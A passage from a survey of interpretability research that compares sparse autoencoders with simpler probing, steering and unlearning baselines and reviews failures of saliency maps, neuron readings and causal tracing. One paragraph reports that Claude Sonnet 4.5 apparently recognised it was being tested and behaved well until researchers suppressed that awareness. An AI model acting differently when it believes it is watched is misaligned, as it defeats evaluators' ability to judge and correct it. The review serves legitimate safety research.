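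The same note criticises averaging interpretability scores over all latents. An autoencoder could have an excellent average score because thousands of its latents each respond to a particular pair of words, which makes them easy to describe, even if a few obscure latents do nearly all the reconstruction. The team recommends also calculating a score that weights each latent by how often it is active. The new penalty tended to improve this weighted score, but the researchers weren't sure it was a real improvement. The penalty might split one obscure latent into several equally obscure ones, and they hadn't tested it on probing or steering. Few conferences would have accepted such an inconclusive result as a separate paper.

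### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering. The post recommends regular tests, which it calls "proxy tasks", of whether research is helping to make advanced AI safe. These tests are more like the harmful-intent task than like proxy metrics such as reconstruction error, which the team now blamed for much of its slow progress in 2024.

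In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the following day, Nanda said that the team hadn't learned much about autoencoders in the first half of 2024 and had been improving mediocre scores without knowing whether the technique was useful. Once it tried practical tasks, it found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that linear probes and steering vectors worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

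Nanda's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Its researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The vector might also have carried other concepts that made the model behave worse, though the DeepMind team considers this unlikely but worth checking.

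The team now recommends trying the simplest method first and checking after about two weeks whether a line of research shows promise. This could prevent a lot of wasted effort, but it would also produce many short projects that stop before anyone knows why they failed, and researchers have little reason to write those up.

Several critics objected to the change. One commenter on the announcement argued that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful tend to miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of theirs. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such constraints, but thought too many already did.

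*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving a personal opinion, compares practical methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to judge whether it will keep working on future models. As evidence of progress, Gao cites a behaviour that took more than two dozen attention heads to explain in 2022. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are much smaller than heads. The comparison is imperfect because the team studied new models trained to have simple circuits, not existing models.

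Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones predicted from an explanation and check whether the network still performs well. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use easier ones. Gao notes that they have little incentive to adopt harder tests, because a paper that passes one may look no more impressive than an older paper that passed an easier one. If so, published work will tend to use lenient tests even when nobody hides a result. A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind.

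*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and force it to pass what it learns through a short list of concepts that people can read. The assistant would need to understand the model thoroughly to predict well, and people could check its predictions. On this view, a sparse list of concepts is worth having because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches how the model stores information.

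In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), yogesh worries that practical scores will crowd out understanding. Interpretability researchers do extra work to examine a model's internals, but the pragmatic approach compares their results with those of methods that skip this work. A project that beat a baseline would then survive even if it taught nobody how the model works, while a real discovery that didn't improve a score might be dropped. The danger is real, but in 2024 the DeepMind team could keep improving its reconstruction scores without learning whether autoencoders were useful for anything.

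### Gemma Scope 2

The team kept releasing autoencoders after deciding to study them less. In December 2025, it published a new collection for the Gemma 3 models, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders for every layer of ten models, a base and a chat version in each of five sizes. It repeats that fundamental research on such tools is no longer a priority but says the team hopes other researchers will find them useful.

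The team applied several lessons from the March post to the new autoencoders. It fine-tuned the autoencoders for chat models on the models' own replies and used a version of the penalty on very frequent latents. It also used Matryoshka training, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations on their own. The March post had singled this out as a promising remedy for feature absorption.

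In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) evaluate the autoencoders mainly by how well they reconstruct activations, how often their latents activate and how well a language model can describe those latents. They note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of quality. Their evaluation doesn't repeat the harmful-intent experiment, so it can't show whether the new autoencoders would have narrowed the gap. They list comparisons with simple baselines on downstream tasks among the problems they hope others will take up.

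Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes sparse autoencoders more positively than the March post does. It compares them to microscopes that "help pinpoint the source of issues", and presents Matryoshka training as a way to find more useful concepts and resolve flaws. The microscope comparison fits the exploratory work that the team still recommends, but the March post is more informative for someone choosing a detector for harmful requests.

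## Other tests of sparse autoencoders, negative and positive

Between October 2024 and October 2026, other researchers also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for classifying text, steering models and removing knowledge. Their results were more varied than those of Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment.

### Probes on 113 data sets

The broadest test of classification is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and three colleagues released in February 2025. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including some they expected to be hard, such as telling whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes on the activations at the text's last token.

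Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The team compared these probes with five methods that used the original activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

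So that a lucky result on the test data couldn't decide the comparison, the team imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data and applies it to new data. They ran this procedure with the baselines $B$ alone and again with the autoencoder probes $S$ added. The value of the autoencoder probes is then

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\hat m_{B\cup S}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\hat m_{B}),$$

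where $\hat m$ is the method that did best on the validation data. The team calls this the "quiver of arrows" test, because it measures whether an extra arrow is worth carrying.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The AUC did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the autoencoder probes selected on the 14 must have done worse on test data, on average, than the methods they replaced, even though they had scored best in validation.

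The team had expected little under these conditions, because an autoencoder discards some information. They hoped that a short list of meaningful concepts would help when an ordinary probe is hard to train, so in separate tests they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and used out-of-distribution test data. With scarce or unbalanced data, autoencoder probes gave no average improvement at any setting, although the procedure picked them for up to 40 data sets. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or test data are out-of-distribution, so for those cases the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse on out-of-distribution data. The core results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

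One of the unfamiliar data sets shows one reason for the failure. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test prompts were French translations of the English ones. A latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description was correct for English text but suggested a much broader latent.

A reader objected that the team had used the same layer for every task. If a layer doesn't represent a concept cleanly, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak cues, while a probe limited to a few latents can't. The reply was that this might favour ordinary probes somewhat but probably wouldn't make a big difference.

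### How a hopeful result turned negative

A few months before the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels posted a more optimistic study on LessWrong, titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" It came out of a two-week research sprint, covered 60 data sets and found that probes trained on autoencoder latents were competitive with ordinary probes. They later changed the title and added a notice that their results were now "substantially more negative".

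The advantage disappeared in stages, one of which involved work by Anthropic. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, posted on its Transformer Circuits Thread, reported preliminary experiments on telling harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. Classifiers built on autoencoder latents did slightly better than those built on the original activations. Anthropic's researchers summarised each prompt by taking each latent's highest value at any token, whereas Kantamneni and Engels had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 data sets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

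Anthropic had summarised the original activations in the same way, which sounds fair but handicaps the baseline. A latent's highest value has a natural meaning, namely how strongly its concept appears anywhere in the prompt. A single number in the original activations usually has no such meaning, and taking its maximum works poorly. The team therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to read. For activations $x_t$ at each token $t$, its score is

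$$\sum_t \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}\,(x_t\cdot v).$$

Training adjusts $q$, which determines each token's weight, and $v$, which determines what the probe detects. When this probe was added to the baselines, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The same thing happened with the case studies that had excited the team most. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it flagged many that CoLA, an established test of grammar, had labelled as correct. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them. But an ordinary logistic regression also flagged the same kind of mislabelled sentence.

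The latent's one remaining advantage was that it agreed with the vote considerably more often than the logistic regression did on sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabeled. Their overall accuracy was about the same, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. Its advantage may exist only because a classifier with a single input has little capacity to learn a data set's mistakes.

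In another data set, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. This led the team to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have found this without an autoencoder, because a logistic regression run over other text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

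If the team had stopped earlier, they could have published a favourable paper in which every number was correct, reporting that autoencoder probes win on about a fifth of data sets and expose errors in a well-known benchmark. A reviewer would have had to think of the missing baselines, and probably test them, to see the problem.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* raises a similar doubt about a favourable 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues. In that study, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, but they used every latent and several tokens, while the ordinary probes read only one token. Newer autoencoders may eventually do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time, which could have been due to chance.

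### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of autoencoder latents. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept. The test set also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

For detecting concepts, the average AUC was 0.942 for the difference between the two classes' average activations, 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.695 for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were limited to the one latent whose published description matched the concept. When the researchers instead picked the latent using 144 labelled training examples per concept, the AUC rose to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap with the other two methods. Most of the gap therefore came from how latents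 were matched to concepts. The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

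which is zero if any of the three grades is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for mentioning the concept in gibberish. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
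| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probes that had been among the best detectors were even worse than autoencoders at steering. Choosing latents for their detection performance slightly lowered the autoencoders' steering score, to 0.157. Evidently, a direction can be good for detecting a concept but bad for steering a model towards it.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper, so they reported a positive result for a new method alongside the negative result for autoencoders. That combination is probably easier to publish than a negative result alone. They also acknowledged that the published descriptions were often shallow and that this explained at least part of the autoencoders' poor performance.

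### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Published descriptions of a latent are usually based on the text that activates it, which may be unrelated to the effect of turning it up. One latent in Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "primary", but steering with it did nothing at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. A latent in a later layer promoted words for hair, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

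To fix this, they measure each latent's effect in advance. They first list the 20 words that the latent's direction promotes most. They then amplify the latent while the model processes a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and find which of those words ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that word has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ words, its value is $(1-r/V)\,p$, and the latent's output score is the increase in this value caused by the amplification. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers and rarely responded to the words they promoted.

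Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test from *AxBench* on Gemma 2 9B, using only latents above a minimum output score:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
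| LoRA, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected latents beat ReFT-r1 at one layer and reached 87% of its score at the other. But some of the improvement did not come from selection. At layer 31, the rerun without selection produced three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues suggest this may be because they drew different instructions or because the language model's grades are unstable. They didn't rerun the competing methods, whose scores might also have risen.

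Selection also means that the autoencoder's average covers only the latents that pass the cut-off, while the competitors' averages cover concepts of every kind. In another of the paper's experiments, even a cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may therefore find no suitable latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For a given tag, such as "baseball", they looked for latents that were active on posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, the autoencoder scored about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA but below prompting.

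When Jørgensen and Hansen tested random latents with their original descriptions, the scores largely agreed with the low ones in *AxBench*. This makes it more likely that the original measurement was sound and that better matching accounts for much of the improvement. Easier concepts account for part of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher on the new topics. Filtering by output score helped only a little, so good labels may matter more than Arad and colleagues' results suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is better suited to research than to products.

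*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods of ranking latents on three tasks. Steering didn't improve steadily with any of them as more top-ranked latents were added. Beyond some number, latents with little or harmful effect outweighed the useful ones.

These studies show that autoencoders with well-chosen latents can match some methods trained for steering. This refutes the strong reading of *AxBench*, that autoencoders are poor at steering in general. No study here has shown them beating prompting, the obvious choice for anyone who just wants a model to talk about something. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled text, which could be used to train a steering direction directly.

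### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology while leaving other knowledge intact. They tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Because a model can get one in four right by guessing, they counted only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The older model, Gemma 2B, did this for 172 questions.

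Turning a relevant latent off had no noticeable effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value whenever it became active. For example, one latent responded to text about natural selection. When they set it to about −20, the model confidently switched to a wrong answer on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, but its predictions of ordinary text barely changed.

The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on other text. On the newer Gemma 2 2B, the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The autoencoder did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's predictions of web text. Farrell and colleagues could have emphasised the web text result and presented the method as a success, but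 they concluded that either autoencoders or the way of intervening on them needed a large change.

After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. Some of its apparent forgetting may therefore be a bias toward answering "A" rather than lost knowledge.

The researchers also ran a control in which the same latents triggered the intervention, but it changed the activations in a random direction. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge, so the learned directions mattered. On the older model, random directions worked just as well, so the autoencoder was useful for recognising the topic but its learned direction contributed nothing.

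This negative result is less settled than the others. A follow-up from March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, argues the opposite. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested many autoencoders on eight measures and found that unlearning depended most on the design and settings. A failure with one or two autoencoders is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

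### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can show that an autoencoder has learned anything. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random values, so its latents' directions never changed. The second had an encoder fixed at random values, which largely determined when each latent was active. The third had a decoder whose directions started at random and could move only a limited distance.

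The restricted autoencoders nearly matched the trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on whether a language model could describe their latents, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French.

The close match on editing came from the version whose directions were only partly random, because training could move them. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ perpendicular to its starting direction, and training can choose where that component points. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically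 have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$. Training could therefore align these latents with real concepts far better than chance would.

The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on most measures. Their editing scores were about 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder, and they explained about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Classification was the exception. At one setting, a random decoder matched the trained one at 0.70. The researchers attribute this to chance, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept.

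They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose components were known. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 components, drawn from 3,200 possible ones. The autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all components were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two-thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the components. One of these designs recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the components.

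When some components were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the components and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well while finding few of the true components. TopK's success in the easier case also shows that the task was possible, so the failure came from particular designs and training methods.

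Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which automated interpretability scores didn't distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. A random model's activations still depend on its input words, so an autoencoder trained on them can have latents that respond to single words, and such latents probably score well.

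Ghosh and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they reduced the training data. On Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as ones trained on 500 million at reconstruction and single-latent classification. Yet in one design, only 2% of the latents closely matched latents in the fully trained version, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the tool. That seems right, because their results make high scores much weaker evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's true concepts, but don't show that trained latents are meaningless.

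Poor measurement can also make autoencoders look worse than they are. To measure a latent's importance, researchers often switch it off at the token where it is most active and record how the model's predictions change. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point and found that, when two of them were compared on Gemma 2 2B, only about 14% of latents were most active at the same token in both. Researchers who compared them in the usual way would therefore measure most latents at different tokens.

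When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, the variation that looked like disagreement about a latent's importance fell from 7.6% of the total to almost nothing, and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma 3 1B. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that causal importance was not a property of the latent, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after correcting the measurement.

### Looking for unknown concepts

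Most of these tests start with a concept that somebody has already named. Testing autoencoders as a tool for discovery would mean having researchers look for something unexpected in a model and comparing how quickly they succeed with different tools.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists a few successes with sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable concepts in a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Karvonen and colleagues used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and did better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single case, and the rigour of the baselines varied.

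Some of these advantages have since shrunk. On the biased classifier, deleting gendered words also worked well. Anthropic has used autoencoders in an auditing game, in which teams try to discover an objective that other researchers have hidden in a model. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline there.

Autoencoders still have practical advantages for exploration. Researchers can look up published descriptions of latents and read the texts that activate them. An autoencoder can also separate several patterns that contribute to a task, while a probe gives one direction for the whole task. Kantamneni and Engels's team thought their baseline might miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important. They also thought autoencoders might win a contest with a short time limit, but they reported no such contest.

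Individual neurons are another baseline, and they need no extra training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which autoencoder latents were worse than neurons at separating different facts about geography. If Cammarata is right that many neurons are easy to interpret, tests of exploration should also include neurons.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. This distinction helps to explain how the results fit together. An autoencoder can contain a useful latent for a concept and still be a poor way to detect it, and a model may not rely on a latent that steers it well. The favourable studies mostly show that useful latents exist and that researchers can find them with more effort. They do not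 overturn the negative results on probing or the advantage of prompting over steering.

The table lists the main comparisons. "Baseline" in the fourth column means that the simpler or established method won.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Winner | Margin | Study and where it first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, unfamiliar prompts | Gemma 2 9B | Linear probe | Baseline | AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower when probing reconstructions | Smith and colleagues, forum post, 2025 |
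| 113 classification tasks | Gemma 2 9B | Best of five methods | Baseline | Autoencoder picked on 14 tasks, slight average loss | *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, preprint, 2025 |
| Bioweapons prompts | One language model | Classifier on highest activations | Autoencoder | Slight | Anthropic, company site, 2024 |
| Concept detection | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Difference of averages | Baseline | AUC 0.942 against 0.695, or 0.917 with labels | Wu and colleagues, preprint, 2025 |
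| Steering | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Prompting | Baseline | 0.894 against 0.165 | Wu and colleagues, preprint, 2025 |
| Steering, latents chosen by effect | Gemma 2 9B | ReFT-r1 | Split by layer | 0.084 behind at layer 20, 0.069 ahead at layer 31 | Arad and colleagues, preprint, 2025 |
| Steering, relabelled latents | Gemma 2 9B | LoRA | About equal | Close to LoRA on several sites, behind prompting | Jørgensen and Hansen, preprint, 2026 |
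| Removing biology knowledge | Gemma 2 2B | RMU | Mixed | More harm to unrelated answers, less to web text | Farrell and colleagues, preprint, 2024 |
| Describing latents, classifying, editing facts | Gemma 2 2B | Partly random autoencoders | About equal | 0.03 ahead, 0.03 ahead, 0.01 behind | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, preprint, 2026 |

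## Reported failures of other interpretability methods

Interpretability tools other than sparse autoencoders have also done worse than early results suggested. Four cases, from 2018 to 2026, have enough published detail to compare who found the problem, how long it took and whether researchers changed their practice.

### Saliency maps

Pixel attribution methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant from 2014, discards negative values while working back through the network, and its maps neatly trace the outlines of objects. Researchers often judged such methods by how convincing the maps looked.

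In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method combining it with GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

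In another test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but could only guess the labels of new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced images strikingly similar to the saliency maps. This helps explain why the maps had seemed convincing, since a bird's outline is a sensible basis for classifying an image as a bird.

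For some other methods, the result depended on which similarity score was used. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over dimmer versions of the image, the bird's shape remained visible after the team had randomised many layers. Similarity scores stayed fairly high if they left out whether a pixel counted for or against the decision, but a score that included this fell to zero almost immediately.

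*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the checks also depends on the task. Its test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test, as did plain gradients. It highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the 2018 result implied, but its maps of ordinary photographs are still poor evidence of what a network has learned.

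Evaluation practice did change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes the randomisation tests alongside other ways of evaluating saliency maps. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduce new ways of explaining image classifiers and report that their maps change when the classifier's weights are random. These examples can't show how many researchers run the tests, and researchers whose maps fail may leave the tests out of their papers.

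### Plausible explanations of random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that the problem extends far beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from interpretability, where probes, circuit searches and sparse autoencoders (see the previous section) produced plausible explanations of random networks.

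In one demonstration, a linear probe on a randomly initialised BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with better-than-chance accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but the probe could still detect the words in the review.

They therefore propose comparing a result with the same analysis of many random networks. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the p-value is

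$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

The team applied this test with 20 random versions of BERT. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, on whether a small language model encodes the locations of places, probes on the final layers clearly outperformed those on random versions of the model.

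With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must therefore beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one matches or beats it, the p-value rises to at least 0.095. The trained model's advantage on film reviews grew in the later layers, so a larger test might have detected it. The result is good evidence that guessing is too weak a baseline, but not that BERT learns nothing about sentiment.

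Comparing a probe's results with those from a random network matters for claims about what a model learned in training. It matters less for practical uses. A company that wants to detect harmful requests needs a probe that works on new requests, even if a probe on a random network would work too. Probing researchers reported high accuracy on random networks as early as 2018, seven years before Méloux and colleagues proposed their test.

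### Neurons in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for neurons in BERT with understandable meanings. Their pilot experiments on a single dataset seemed to succeed, but many of the interpretations did not hold when they tested them on other text. They reported this failure in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which gives the example of a neuron that had seemed to respond to song titles.

To measure the problem, they collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in a random sample, and did the same for random directions in activation space. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two people examined each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions and 4 of the 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns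 each.

The sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons showed patterns no more often than the sentences furthest along random directions, which is evidence against neurons having special meanings. The paper's main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction means. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster lies furthest along a given direction in each collection.

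The number of patterns reported also varied among the people looking for them. One reported an average of 0.56 per set and another 1.6, though they did not all see the same sets.

The paper also reports that for about 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased, in all four collections. Chance would produce such a trend in a single collection only 1.7% of the time, and in all four far less often. So some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning, but reading the ten sentences with the highest activations is a poor way to find them.

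*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions the illusion as a problem with using dataset samples to interpret neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word. It draws its examples from a mixture of text collections, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text.

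Researchers still usually describe autoencoder latents from the texts that activate them most. The latent for "living room" that did not activate on the phrase in French is a recent example of the same problem.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a language model stores a fact, and ROME, a method for changing the fact by editing the weights of one layer. They used causal tracing to choose the layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to support the idea that researchers can learn where to change a fact by finding where it is stored.

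Causal tracing begins with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the probability returns:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

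A score near 1 suggests that the restored activations carry the fact. In practice, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing scores predicted how well the editing method ROME worked on individual facts. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, and measured how much ROME raised the probability of a false replacement. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

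Those percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so once the layer was known, little variation remained for the tracing scores to explain. However, the team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the tracing scores to explain, but they still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

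Hase and colleagues saw the largest improvements when they edited the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, the kind causal tracing uses. They conclude that causal tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, but an edit elsewhere may override that fact. They still see some value in tracing, since it had helped reveal the importance of the last word of the subject, where ROME does work better. They tested only short factual prompts on two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

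Later work has made the result less surprising. Méloux and colleagues point to evidence that networks can often produce the same output in several ways. An experiment can correctly measure the effect of changing one component without showing that the mechanism operates only there.

The failure didn't make ROME's edits any less effective, and related techniques remain in use, including the activation patching in Jacopin's 2026 study of rhymes. The main lesson was that a successful edit at the place suggested by a tracing experiment doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there, because an edit elsewhere might work just as well.

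### Activation oracles

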